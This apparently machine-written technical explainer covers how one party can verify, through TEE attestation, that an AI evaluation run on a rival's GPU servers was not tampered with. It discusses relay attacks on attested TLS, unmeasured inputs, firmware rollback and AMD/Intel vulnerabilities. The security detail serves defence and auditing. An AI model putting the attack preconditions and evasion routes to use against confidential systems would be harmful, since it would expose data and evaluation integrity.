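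The standards work took longer to change. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, had adopted a project that implemented attestation during the handshake. The project's maintainers declared it vulnerable on 17 July and archived it on 22 July. The draft standard's authors withdrew it the next day. A successor draft keeps attestation during the handshake and adds another round of attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that the attestation during the handshake is still open to relay, because nothing in the report derives from a secret shared by the two sides.

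More advisories followed, and by 6 September the researchers had listed 14, some for the same flaw and several rated critical. Privasys, another affected vendor, moved to attestation after the handshake on 4 September. In the September version of the document, Sardar and colleagues still count Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

The security firm Trail of Bits had already reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the relay attacks. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, who work on Cocos AI, responded to the research in *TLS and TEEs*, where they repeat the researchers' remark that the review used no formal methods. A verifier should therefore ask whether anyone has formally analysed the protocol, even if a reputable firm has audited the code.

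### How serious the flaw is

According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an attacker must first extract the private key that the enclave uses for the connection. It lists three ways: physical access to the server, attacks on the processor's speculative execution, and side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, rates the attack as local and highly complex. On this reading, the flaw matters only if the enclave has already failed to protect that key.

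Sardar and colleagues argue that attestation during the handshake fails in practice "even without physical access", because the connection key can leak in ordinary ways. Software in the virtual machine may generate the key from poor randomness, start from a cloned state, or receive the key from outside. The September version of their document cites a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that any particular TLS system can be broken.

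Vendors read the results more narrowly. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, writes that the research broke one way of binding reports to connections, but not the hardware or attestation itself. Van Lare is vice-president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the description is accurate, since the research assumes that the hardware's root of trust is sound.

Much of the disagreement arises because the claims apply to different methods. The vulnerability database's condition that an attacker needs a stolen key doesn't apply to a system that puts only a nonce in the report, because that system can fail without one. The condition does apply to Cocos AI, which includes a hash of its public key. Miladinovic and colleagues say their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the enclave, and concede that its security "reduces entirely to this single assumption".

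The severity score is also weak evidence that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. Sardar and colleagues reach that conclusion by comparing their 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on enclave hardware. But their comparison has no score for TEE.fail, which has no CVE number and did more damage to attestation than most of the attacks that have one.

The assumption about the private key is a serious weakness for B, because TEE.fail extracted keys from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. If A could do the same with a connection key, it could relay a genuine AMD report that it couldn't forge. Cocos AI makes this harder by generating a new key for each connection, so A would have to extract the key while B's handshake was waiting. On Intel servers, A wouldn't need a relay if it had stolen an attestation key.

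### The proposed fixes

Sardar and colleagues propose two changes. One keeps attestation in the handshake but ties the report to the connection through the server's handshake signature. This reaches level 2 but still doesn't cover the key that encrypts application data. Cocos AI planned to adopt this change.

The researchers prefer the other change, which is to attest after the handshake. Both ends of a TLS connection can then compute an exporter, a value derived from the connection's secrets that an outsider can't work out. The enclave puts a hash of the nonce and the exporter in its report, and B compares it with the hash computed at its own end:

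field = H(nonce ‖ exporter)

where ‖ means joining two strings. In a relay, the front server shares one exporter with B and a different one with the back server, so the hashes don't match. A message in the IETF TLS mailing list's *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* thread states the general lesson: without a tie through exporters, a report stays open to relay. Sardar and colleagues believe that attestation after the handshake can reach level 3. "Believe" is the right word, since formal analysis of their own proposal was still under way in spring 2026.

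Miladinovic and colleagues point out the drawback that some application data flows before attestation is complete. B can avoid this by sending nothing secret until the report has passed. Long runs need repeated attestation anyway, so Sardar and colleagues see little reason to add a separate mechanism to the handshake.

The exporter helps only if the enclave computes it from its own connection. If the back server's program put values from outside into its reports, A could give it the front server's exporter, and the relay would work again. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) handles a similar problem with a different design, TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's g^*y* in the report only if g^*y* belongs to an active connection on that machine. The approved kernel and TLS software have to enforce this, so B must have read them.

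Van Lare recommends attesting the enclave first, giving it a shared secret, and using that secret to set up the connection. An impostor without the secret can't authenticate. To make sure only the right enclave gets the secret, B would have to encrypt it to a key generated inside the enclave and named in the report, so the scheme would also fail if A could extract keys from the enclave.

### Other evidence about which machine is answering

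*PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relays using a key that an enclave can derive only on a particular machine. One enclave encrypts the verifier's nonce with this key when it produces the report, and the application's enclave decrypts the nonce. If A has relayed the request to another machine, the two enclaves derive different keys and the decryption fails. This would expose A's two-server arrangement unless A could extract the derived key.

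The proof of ownership in *TEE Anchor* would help B no more than Intel's ownership endorsement, since the owner is A.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that identifies a GPU without using the manufacturer's keys. The program measures how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different regions of memory and uses these timings as a fingerprint. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the fingerprint barely changed, with a median variation of 0.09 clock cycles. It also distinguished two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but they were different products, so the test doesn't show that the method can tell A's eight identical GPUs apart. The paper relies on earlier fingerprinting research for that.

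The same paper estimates location from network delay. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the machine is near the measuring point. With 168 usable measuring points, the method placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. A host can add delay to make a machine seem farther away, but it can't make the machine seem closer. Alpay and Alpay regard manufacturer attestation as stronger where it exists, and say that their certificate works for cooperative hosts. B can't assume that A is cooperative, but can use the certificate as supporting evidence.

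### Joining the CPU and GPU reports

A could also relay only the GPU's part of the attestation, as in the TEE.fail attack. So B has to know that the GPU that signed the report is the one doing the work for the attested virtual machine.

Software inside the virtual machine makes this connection. The driver negotiates session keys with the GPU through a protocol called SPDM. If the software checks that the same GPU identity authenticated the session and signed the report, a report from another GPU will fail the check, and that other GPU won't have the keys to the data. B can rely on this check only if the CPU's measurements show that the virtual machine loaded that software.

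CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) tested how well this works in practice. CENSUS, a security company in Athens, used early-access machines on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Intel's service for checking CPU and GPU evidence together did not work there at the time, because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS joined the two by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce. The server, inside the confidential virtual machine, generates a key pair and a certificate, and requests a CPU report covering the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
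2. The client checks the report's signature, measurements and nonce, and checks that the hash matches the certificate it received.
3. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server presents the same certificate.
4. The server generates another nonce, checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, and runs the GPU attestation.
5. The server returns the result as a signed token. The client validates it with NVIDIA's service and then sends its workload over the same server.

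Because the CPU report contains the certificate's hash, a plain relay fails at step 3 unless A has the certificate's private key. The GPU part is weaker because the server picks the nonce in step 4, so the client must rely entirely on the server's code for assurance that the GPU evidence is new. B should have the agreed program derive the GPU nonce from B's own nonce.

CENSUS also found that the GPU report covers the firmware that the driver loads but doesn't guarantee the integrity of the driver itself, which holds the session's keys. A malicious driver could interfere with the session or its encryption. CENSUS concludes that the CPU side has to verify the driver, for example with Linux features that check files against known hashes. The GPU report also doesn't show whether the virtual machine has set the GPU to its ready state.

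The company also found a bug in Intel's checking service, which it considered non-malicious and reported to Intel. It advises clients to compare the service's token with the original report, because otherwise the service replaces the hardware as the root of trust. B should therefore look for its nonce in the signed report itself.

### Eight GPUs

On A's server, the agreed program has to set up a session with each GPU and collect eight reports, plus evidence from the switches if the GPUs run as a group.

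A checking program that only counts valid reports might accept eight that all came from one chip. A could then keep one GPU in confidential mode, leave the other seven open, and read the questions or change the results on those seven. To prevent this, the program should compare the device certificates, which contain a different key for each GPU. Even valid reports from eight different GPUs don't protect the links between H100s, which are unencrypted and which A can reach.

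### B's checklist

1. Generate a new random nonce for each request. Derive the GPU nonces from it, and reject any report that contains a different value.
2. Connect to the server and complete the handshake before asking for a report. Send no questions and no keys yet.
3. Check that the CPU report's 64-byte field matches a hash of the nonce and the exporter from B's own end of the connection.
4. Read the agreed program to confirm that it computes the exporter itself and accepts no substitute from outside.
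5. Compare the processor's identifier with the list from the inspection.
6. Confirm from the CPU's measurements that the virtual machine loaded the agreed GPU driver and checking program.
7. Require reports from eight different GPUs, and from the switches if the server uses them as a group.
8. Release the key to the questions over the same connection. If the connection drops, start again from the first step.
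9. When the test ends, send a new nonce and request a final report, with the 71% included in the hash alongside the nonce and the exporter.

If A's system can attest only during the handshake, B should ask for a separate report afterward. If A's software can't provide one, B should not send its questions.

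## Matching the measurements to code that someone has read

B now has a fresh report from A's server containing a set of hashes. To learn anything about the test from those hashes, B has to know which files were hashed and what those files do.

### What the chips hash

Both CPU platforms measure the virtual machine's firmware at launch. On TDX, software adds measurements of the later boot stages to the runtime registers. On SEV-SNP, measured direct boot extends the launch measurement to the kernel and the initial file system.

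The launch measurement usually doesn't cover the test program, because the operating system loads it from disk later. ANSSI also points out that software can add memory pages after launch, and that the report does not reflect their contents. The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of software checks the next one before running it. B has to read all the software in the chain, but can then confirm from the launch measurement alone that A used that chain.

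Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a chain of this kind for a system that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside enclaves on AMD processors. The launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the start-up options. The initial file system checks the main file system against a hash it contains, so nobody can change the main file system without changing the initial one, and with it the launch measurement. The main file system contains a loader that checks each further package, including the application, against a list of expected hashes and a signed proof that the hash is in a log kept by another company. Meta can update the application separately from the base system, so the enclave includes these proofs in every attestation.

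More simply, B could ask for an initial file system that contains the hash of a disk image with the test program on it. One launch measurement then covers everything up to and including the test program.

For the GPUs, B relies on the 64 records in each GPU's report. Gu and colleagues traced how NVIDIA's checking program handles them. The program reads the identifiers of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU) from the report, then downloads the matching manifests from NVIDIA. Each manifest is a signed file that lists the permitted hashes for one version. The program checks the signature on each manifest and compares every record with the permitted hashes. If any record doesn't match, it treats the GPU as not being in the expected state.

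The identifiers in the report determine which manifests the program downloads, so the program compares an old driver with the old driver's manifest. A match shows that the GPU runs some version NVIDIA released, which may not be a version B would accept. Meta writes the permitted VBIOS and switch versions into its own checking code, and B should do the same in the test program.

### The extend operation

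A machine may load hundreds of files as it starts, but a measurement register holds a single hash. The extend operation combines any number of files into that one value:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(item))

Suppose the register starts at r₀, a string of zeros, and the machine loads the items *a*, *b* and *c* in that order.

r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ H(*a*))

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(*b*))

r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ H(*c*))

Written out in full, r₃ = H(H(H(r₀ ‖ H(*a*)) ‖ H(*b*)) ‖ H(*c*)).

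If A changes one byte of *b* to make *b′*, then H(*b′*) differs from H(*b*). This changes the input to the second step, so r₂ and r₃ also change, even though *a* and *c* are unchanged. The values could only agree if A had found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash.

The register's value also depends on the order in which software loads. If the machine loads *b* before *a*, the register holds H(H(r₀ ‖ H(*b*)) ‖ H(*a*)) after two steps. This equals r₂ only if H(*a*) = H(*b*), or if A has again found a collision. The order matters to B because software that loads early can interfere with software that loads later.

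A can't restore the register afterwards either, because software can extend it but can't set it to a chosen value. After loading an unapproved file, A would have to find further items that bring the register back to r₃, which means finding an input that hashes to a given output.

B can't work out *a*, *b* and *c* from r₃. It can either compute r₃ from its own copies of the files, or ask A's server for a log of the individual hashes and repeat the calculation. The log doesn't need a signature, because a false log would lead to a different final value.

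All this holds only for the bytes that go into the hash. In its review of Meta's system, Trail of Bits found that the hash of a folder of prompts or model weights mistakenly left out the file names (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*). The system hashed the contents of each file, then hashed the results together in alphabetical order of file name. In the paper's example, a folder contains one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. Someone could rename the files so that the system used the prompt for short conversations in long ones, without changing the folder's hash.

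The reviewers rated this low severity and suggested packing each folder into a single archive and hashing that. Meta left it as it was, arguing that these folders can't introduce unmeasured code and that its internal code review limits the risk. That answer would not help B, because B can't rely on A's internal controls.

### From bytes to behaviour

If the measurements match, B knows only which bytes A's server loaded. To know how those bytes behave, B has to read the source code and confirm that it produces those bytes.

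A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible because the compiler writes the date or a folder name into its output. If the build is reproducible, B can compile the agreed source on its own computer, hash the result and use the hash as the reference value. Otherwise, B's hash and A's will differ for innocent reasons, and B can't tell those differences from a hidden change. Even with a reproducible build, B still has to trust the compiler, since a compiler that inserts the same hidden code for both sides will give them matching hashes.

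When Hess and colleagues began their review in early 2025, somebody at Meta compiled the virtual machine's firmware by hand, and the deployment system fetched it from internal storage. The reviewers imagine a developer who alters the firmware so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of the kernel's hash instead of all 32. The firmware would behave normally in tests but accept files it should reject. If the developer made the change during a routine update, Meta would approve and publish the new hash, and every later attestation would match it.

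Meta has since automated its builds, put its source code or checksums under version control, and moved the language model software to vLLM, an open-source project. Hess and colleagues still consider the finding only partly resolved, because outsiders can't yet reproduce the images and so can't be fully assured by reading the source code.

Cloud customers are often worse placed than B, which has no cloud company between it and A's server. According to ANSSI, no cloud offering of confidential virtual machines lets a customer audit the whole boot chain. The provider often withholds the first firmware, and the checks usually stop once the kernel has started, before the customer's own program runs. ANSSI says customers can already close these gaps on machines they control directly, although doing so takes expert knowledge. A and B could agree on open-source firmware, a kernel that checks the main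 file system, and reproducible builds for all of it, as ANSSI asks of cloud providers. If A refuses, B should conclude very little from matching hashes.

Someone also has to read the code, which is slow. Trail of Bits put six consultants on Meta's system for a total of 12 working weeks, and NCC Group (2025), another security firm, spent 115 person-days on the same service, for a combined total of about 35 working weeks. The Trail of Bits team did not review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, and it missed the relay attacks. B can do little to stop its reviewers from missing things, but it can insist on a small test program that contains only what the test needs.

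### Public logs of accepted software

Most people who depend on an enclave will never read its code. For them, a public log of accepted measurements can replace a private agreement like the one between A and B.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process AI requests too demanding for a user's own device, is a well-known example. In the announcement quoted in Willison's *11th June 2024* (2024), Apple promises to publish the software image of every production build and says that users' devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The list is an append-only log, so Apple can add entries but can't quietly remove them. If Apple wanted to run a version that recorded one person's requests, it would have to list that version where researchers could see it, or that person's phone wouldn't connect.

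Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that the servers have no mechanism for widening staff access while they are running, for example by loading more software. Without this rule, an engineer could start an image listed in the log and then add software that is not listed.

The log makes misconduct discoverable but does not prevent it. According to a copy of Apple's announcement on ComputerBase, Apple publishes each image within 90 days of listing it in the log, or when the related software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A device can therefore trust an image for weeks before any outsider has inspected it. Researchers also receive compiled programs, which take much longer to understand than source code. Hess and colleagues describe Meta's standard as "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may be present as long as someone will probably find it eventually.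 This may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but discovery would come too late for B, whose questions lose their value as soon as A has seen them. B's reviewers therefore have to finish before B releases the key.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps Meta's log and signs each entry. Meta notes that this is a simple log, not one based on a Merkle tree, in which a single hash commits to every entry. Anyone who saved an earlier version of that hash could check that nobody had since altered or removed anything. Without a Merkle tree, users have to trust Cloudflare not to do so. Hess and colleagues raised this issue, and Meta left it unresolved, replying that two separate companies would have to cooperate to cheat.

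They also found a more serious fault, since fixed. Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored, and WhatsApp did not check which log an entry came from, so it would have accepted an image listed only in a test log. If A and B use a log, both should keep full copies of it, and the test program's reference value should name the log as well as the entry.

Sina's *苹果确认采用英伟达GPU 顶级云端AI部署在谷歌云* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new version of Siri runs on Blackwell GPUs. The service now also depends on GPU firmware whose source NVIDIA keeps private, whatever Apple publishes about its own software.

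### Parts of the GPU software that B can't read

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver and attestation tools. Gu and colleagues report that most of the rest is closed source, including the firmware of the GPU's internal security and control processors and much of CUDA, the software that programs use to run work on the GPU.

| Software on A's server | What B can compare its hash with | Can B read the source? |
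|---|---|---|
| Test program, kernel and file systems | B's own build | Yes, if A and B agree on open components |
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | B's own build of the open version | Yes |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | The copy that NVIDIA distributes | No |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA's signed manifest | No |

The CPU's measurements have to cover the software in the first three rows, since all of it runs inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA writes the GPU firmware, computes its hashes and signs the manifest, so a match shows that NVIDIA approved the firmware, but B has to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does.

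Approved software can still have weaknesses. Gu and colleagues examined six data paths between the virtual machine and an H100. On the path that carries commands to the GPU's control processor, NVIDIA's software encrypted the commands but left most of the accompanying metadata readable and open to change. The researchers conclude that a host could reorder, repeat or drop commands, which "may partially undermine execution integrity". They reported this to NVIDIA. The GPU's measurements would not reveal the problem, because the approved version works this way. The researchers listed the protection on the CUDA path as unknown because they couldn't read the code.

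None of this suggests that NVIDIA has hidden anything in its firmware, but B could not rule that out by comparing hashes.

### Inputs that no hash covers

A program's behaviour depends on its code and everything that code reads. The launch measurement may cover all the code and still miss a settings file, a description of the hardware or a model prompt. Trail of Bits' review of Meta's system is the best public record of this problem, because Meta was in much the same position as A. It owned the machines and wanted to know whether its own staff could defeat the protection.

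The reviewers had the source code, the documentation and running test machines. They rated eight of their 28 findings as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational. Three of the high-severity findings concerned freshness, firmware versions and the identity of the processors. The other five concerned gaps in what Meta measured or in what anyone could compare the measurements with, including the missing reproducible builds and the unchecked log names.

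One of the remaining three was a settings file that each virtual machine read from a disk supplied by the host, after the chip had taken the launch measurement. The file set environment variables, named values that programs read when they start, and some of these can make a program load additional code. A Meta engineer with access to the host could therefore have run their own code inside the enclave with full privileges, and the attestation would still have matched. The enclave now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters drawn from letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

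The host also supplied ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it is running on and can contain small programs that it runs at startup. The launch measurement did not cover the tables, so the host could have described an imaginary device with access to the virtual machine's memory. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker could have used this to take messages or encryption keys while the report still verified. Meta replaced the firmware with a version based on Google's Project Oak. The launch measurement now includes the expected hash of the tables, and the firmware rejects tables that don't match it.

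The last of the five is that the virtual machines running the language models did not verify their GPUs' attestation. The GPUs could produce signed reports, but the reports had no effect on whether the service started. Meta fixed this by running NVIDIA's checking tool on the GPUs and switches before the main service starts. In the current design, the host passes NVIDIA's manifests to the virtual machine. This is safe only if measured code checks the signatures on them, since otherwise the host could choose the values it has to match.

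Another finding, which the reviewers rated as low, concerned a check Meta had written to compare model files and prompts with the log. When the reviewers altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway. Someone who read only the checking code would have found nothing wrong with it. B should test what happens after each check fails.

By August 2025 Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 findings and partly resolved four. The eight it left open were all low or informational. It had fully resolved six of the eight serious findings and partly resolved the other two, which were the lack of reproducible builds and the weak evidence about which processors were Meta's. Trail of Bits describes the faults as gaps in implementation rather than flaws in the idea of enclaves, and expects other systems to repeat them. That seems right, but it is limited comfort to B,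 because Meta paid for the review, opened its code to it and wanted the gaps closed, while A may want some of them left open.

Other systems have similar gaps. Trail of Bits has also disclosed vulnerabilities in confidential systems that use LUKS2, a common method of disk encryption, which let someone with access to the disks read and change confidential data. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how administrators of a server cluster can use a standard command to open a session with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. The measurements don't cover what the administrators type there. The EnclaveX system uses a module in the guest's kernel to hash the AI application as it runs, and withholds the decryption keys until that hash has passed a check.

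ANSSI advises treating everything from the host as untrusted, including interrupts, device memory and ACPI tables. It notes that an ordinary kernel trusts these inputs because its designers assumed the hardware was trustworthy. Meta's reviewers found that the kernel still accepted input through several ports that the service did not need, and Meta now permits only the ports on a short list.

### What this means for the 71%

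In a test of an AI model, an input that looks harmless can change the score. Suppose the agreed program reads the number of attempts per question from a settings file on A's disk, and counts a question as correct if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 46% chance of answering each question correctly would score about 46% with one attempt. With two independent attempts, its expected score would be 1 − 0.54², or about 71%. A could make this change by replacing a 1 with a 2 in a file that nobody hashed. Every signature and measurement would still be valid, and the program would still do exactly what its source code describes.

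A real service can have many such inputs. Besides code, Meta's log has separate entries for prompts, model files, integrity-check thresholds and a list of trending topics. B can handle the inputs to its own test in a few ways.

| Input | Risk if A controls it | What B can require |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts, answer length and other settings | A inflates or lowers the score | Fixed values inside the measured program |
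| Questions and marking key | A substitutes easier questions | B sends them over the attested connection |
| Instructions given to the model before each question | A adds hints | Fixed text inside the measured program |
| Model weights | A supplies a different model | The program hashes the files, with their names, and adds the result to the final report |
| Hardware tables and start-up options | A gains access to the enclave's memory | Hashes in the launch measurement |
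| Files that must change during the run | A slips in new settings | Measured code that accepts only a narrow format |

Trail of Bits says that negative testing, or feeding a system bad inputs to see whether it refuses them, would have caught many of its findings. B can do this before the real test, on its own machine running the same image. It changes one input at a time and confirms that either the launch measurement changes, the program refuses to start or the score is unaffected. Since B can only test the inputs it knows about, its reviewers should first list every place in the source code where the program reads outside input.

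Every input on that list must be part of a measurement, pass a check in measured code, or be unable to change what the program does. If any input meets none of these conditions, the matching hashes do not support any conclusion about how the program behaved, and B should not accept the 71%.

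## Checking firmware versions, updates and revocation

Once the measurements match, B knows what software A's server loaded. That software still depends on firmware from Intel or AMD and from NVIDIA. B can't read most of that firmware, and one vulnerability in it can undo the protection of everything above it.

*Staleus* (2026) describes such a hole. It is part of XCA, a family of attacks on AMD's server processors named by researchers at ETH Zurich. On the two processors they tested, a host that controlled the hypervisor could read and change the memory of a "fully attested" virtual machine, and the attack worked every time. On such a server, A could read B's questions or raise the count of correct answers while the agreed program ran. The chip would be genuine, the launch measurement would match, and the final report containing the 71% would have a valid signature, so B's only warning would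 be an old firmware version number.

### Version numbers tied to the signing key

Unlike an ordinary version number, which changes with every release, a security version number goes up when the manufacturer closes a security hole, so a verifier can set a minimum and reject anything lower. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that AMD's third-generation EPYC processors have such a number, from 0 to 255, for each of three components: the security processor's boot loader, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the microcode, low-level code that controls how the CPU carries out instructions.

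A minimum is useful only if A can't lie about the version. In AMD's earlier enclaves, one fixed key signed the reports for every version. An attacker could reinstall old firmware with a known hole, take the key, and sign reports that claimed the newest version. This is a rollback attack, and SEV-SNP counters it by giving each version its own key. The chip starts from a secret seed and hashes it repeatedly:

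S₂₅₄ = H(S₂₅₅), S₂₅₃ = H(S₂₅₄), and so on down to S₀.

Firmware with version number 24 receives S₂₄. If A rolls back to version 23 and exploits its security hole, A gets S₂₃ and can compute every lower seed, but would have to run the hash backwards to get S₂₄. Each component has its own chain, which starts from a seed that the previous component passes on. B can check that the version numbers in AMD's certificate for the resulting key meet B's minimum.

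Shen and Qin defeated this scheme on a third-generation EPYC by extracting the seed at the top of the chain. They used only software, starting from old firmware with a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021. Anyone with that seed can compute the key for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released. As a defence, Shen and Qin propose changing the chip's hardware, its permanent boot code or the way it derives keys. B should refuse reports from this generation of processors, because even the highest version number in a report could be false.

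Reports from later AMD processors give three sets of firmware versions: those running now, those at the virtual machine's launch, and the lowest to which the host can still return. AMD lets hosts update some firmware without a restart, so A could launch the virtual machine on a vulnerable version, interfere with it, and update before B's nonce arrived. B should apply its minimum to all three sets. A February bulletin (AMD, 2026) also lists a flaw, CVE-2025-52536, that could let a privileged attacker downgrade the firmware despite the lock against doing so.

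### Intel's status labels and lists that expire

Intel publishes a signed list of levels for each type of processor. Each level has a minimum version number for every component and a label, such as "out of date". The checking service starts at the newest level and moves down until it finds one whose minimums the machine meets, then gives the machine that level's label. Suppose the newest level requires (8, 8, 3) and the one below it, labeled out of date, requires (7, 7, 3). A machine with (9, 7, 3) is out of date because its second number is below 8, even though its first number is higher than required.

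| Label | Meaning | What B should do |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | Every component meets the current level | Continue |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but code in the enclave may need its own defence against a known weakness | Find that defence in the source code |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but a setting on the machine may leave a weakness open | Have A change the setting and send a new report |
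| OutOfDate | Some component is below the current level | Reject |
| Revoked | Intel no longer considers this level trustworthy | Reject |

Other labels combine these. The labels reflect only the flaws that Intel commits to fixing, which is why the servers that TEE.fail broke through physical access were still labeled UpToDate.

The list of levels normally expires about 30 days after Intel issues it, and Intel's lists of revoked certificates also expire. Data centres often keep local copies of these lists, so A may offer B its own. If Intel issues a list of levels on 1 June and marks A's firmware out of date in a new one on 10 June, A could still present the old list until about 1 July, because its signature would be valid and it would not have expired. B should fetch the lists directly from Intel and reject any edition with a lower serial number than one it has already seen.

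Intel also builds in a grace period. It offers revised lists either early, usually on the day it publishes a flaw, or on a standard schedule about six weeks later, which is the default. Cloud companies need the time to update thousands of servers, but A's unrepaired server can keep its good label for up to six weeks after the flaw becomes public. B should therefore request the early list. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, machines with SGX flaws published in 2022 kept a trusted status for months.

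AMD has no equivalent labels. It publishes minimum version numbers in its security bulletins, and each verifier has to apply them.

### One repair, from discovery to enforcement

In 2024, Google's security researchers found that AMD's processors would accept microcode that AMD hadn't written. The processors checked AMD's signature with a function that is secure only while its key stays secret, but every chip of a generation needed the same key. The key in a first-generation chip was the example key printed in a US government standard, and AMD reused it until at least the fourth generation. According to AMD, an attacker with administrator rights on the machine could load malicious microcode and destroy the secrecy and integrity of a confidential virtual machine. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, has a severity of 7.2 out of 10.

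The dates below come from AMD's bulletin and from Google's notices, which Solar Designer (2025) quotes in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a post to a security mailing list.

| Date | What happened | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reported the flaw to AMD | 0 |
| 13–17 December 2024 | AMD gave its customers a fix under embargo | 79–83 |
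| By 21 January 2025 | The computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a public web page | 118 |
| 3 February 2025 | AMD and Google announced the flaw | 131 |
| 5 March 2025 | Google published the details and its tools | 161 |
| 7 April 2025 | AMD added its fifth-generation (Zen 5) processors to the affected list | 194 |

AMD replaced the weak function with a secure hash and updated the security processor so that the new check is in place before the CPU can install any microcode. On some processors, the SEV firmware also needed an update so that the attestation report would show the fix. Server owners had to install a new BIOS and restart their machines. Once the version number rises, the chip derives a new signing key and AMD issues a new certificate for it.

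Verifiers were responsible for the last step, rejecting the old versions. In its bulletin, AMD told them to require SEV-SNP firmware number 24 on third-generation EPYC processors and 23 on the fourth generation, but it set no date for older versions to stop passing. If B had never raised its minimum, A's unrepaired server would still pass B's version check today.

The embargo favours the host in a dispute between rivals. AMD's customers had the fix at least 48 days before the public knew of the flaw, and they could compare it with the old version to see what had changed. If A bought its servers directly from AMD or built them itself, it might have been among those customers, while B would have had no reason to ask for a higher version. Owners of fifth-generation servers were even worse off, because Google had published its tools 33 days before AMD listed their processors, and AMD was still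 aiming to release the server fix in April.

### Valid reports for false contents

With malicious microcode, A could break into a virtual machine after launch. Mior, another attack by ETH Zurich researchers, can also falsify the measurement that the chip signs. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes it as software-only. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the chip's attestation reports described the harmless image. In a separate test, they turned on debugging in a virtual machine whose settings forbade it, and read and changed its memory in all 1,000 attempts.

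Mior would therefore let A pass off a rigged test program on an AMD server, as DDRop would on an Intel server once someone had installed a device in it. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus an add-in device such as a graphics card, and A has all of these. The team modified the BIOS for its tests, which AMD's threat model allows for because it treats the BIOS as untrusted.

This weakens joint custody as a remedy for physical attacks. Guards from both sides could stop A from opening the server, but A could still change the BIOS and hypervisor remotely. Joint custody therefore has to cover the machine's administration too, so that A's staff can't change the BIOS or hypervisor without B's agreement.

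AMD treats attacks like these, unlike physical attacks, as its responsibility. According to The Hacker News, AMD lists repaired SEV firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attack became public, and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in December. Customers then have to get a BIOS update from those makers. The team tested one fifth-generation processor and considers the third and fourth generations potentially affected. Until A has installed the repair and B can see it in the report, an AMD report from A's server gives B about as much assurance as A's word.

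XCA traces Mior and related flaws to the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor, which AMD designed for machines whose BIOS and hypervisor were trusted. Under SEV-SNP, neither is trusted, but both can still change the network's settings. The researchers think the network's configuration is too complex to test exhaustively, so more flaws of this kind seem likely.

An earlier member of the family, Fabricked, also allowed forged reports, as Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, showed. The minimum versions in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) are a starting point for B:

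| Processor | Minimum SEV-SNP firmware number | What else B should require |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (third generation) | 29, plus a flag for the repair | Another processor, because the version can be false |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (fourth generation) | 28 | The Mior repair, or AMD's statement that the processor is unaffected |
| EPYC 9005 (fifth generation) | 5 | The Mior repair |

The version numbers can't be compared between generations, and they don't reflect every repair. For the flaw in the bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD tells verifiers to check a separate flag, bit 5 in the report's platform information, and notes that the boot loader's version number did not change in the third-generation package. If B checked only that number, it couldn't tell a repaired machine from an unrepaired one. Exploiting the flaw requires physical access, which A has, so B should require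 the flag.

### Revocation at NVIDIA

The host can also change a GPU's firmware. The threat model of Gu and colleagues includes an adversary who may reflash the VBIOS or update other firmware. An old version with a security hole would still have NVIDIA's signature, so the test program's list of permitted GPU versions should exclude such versions.

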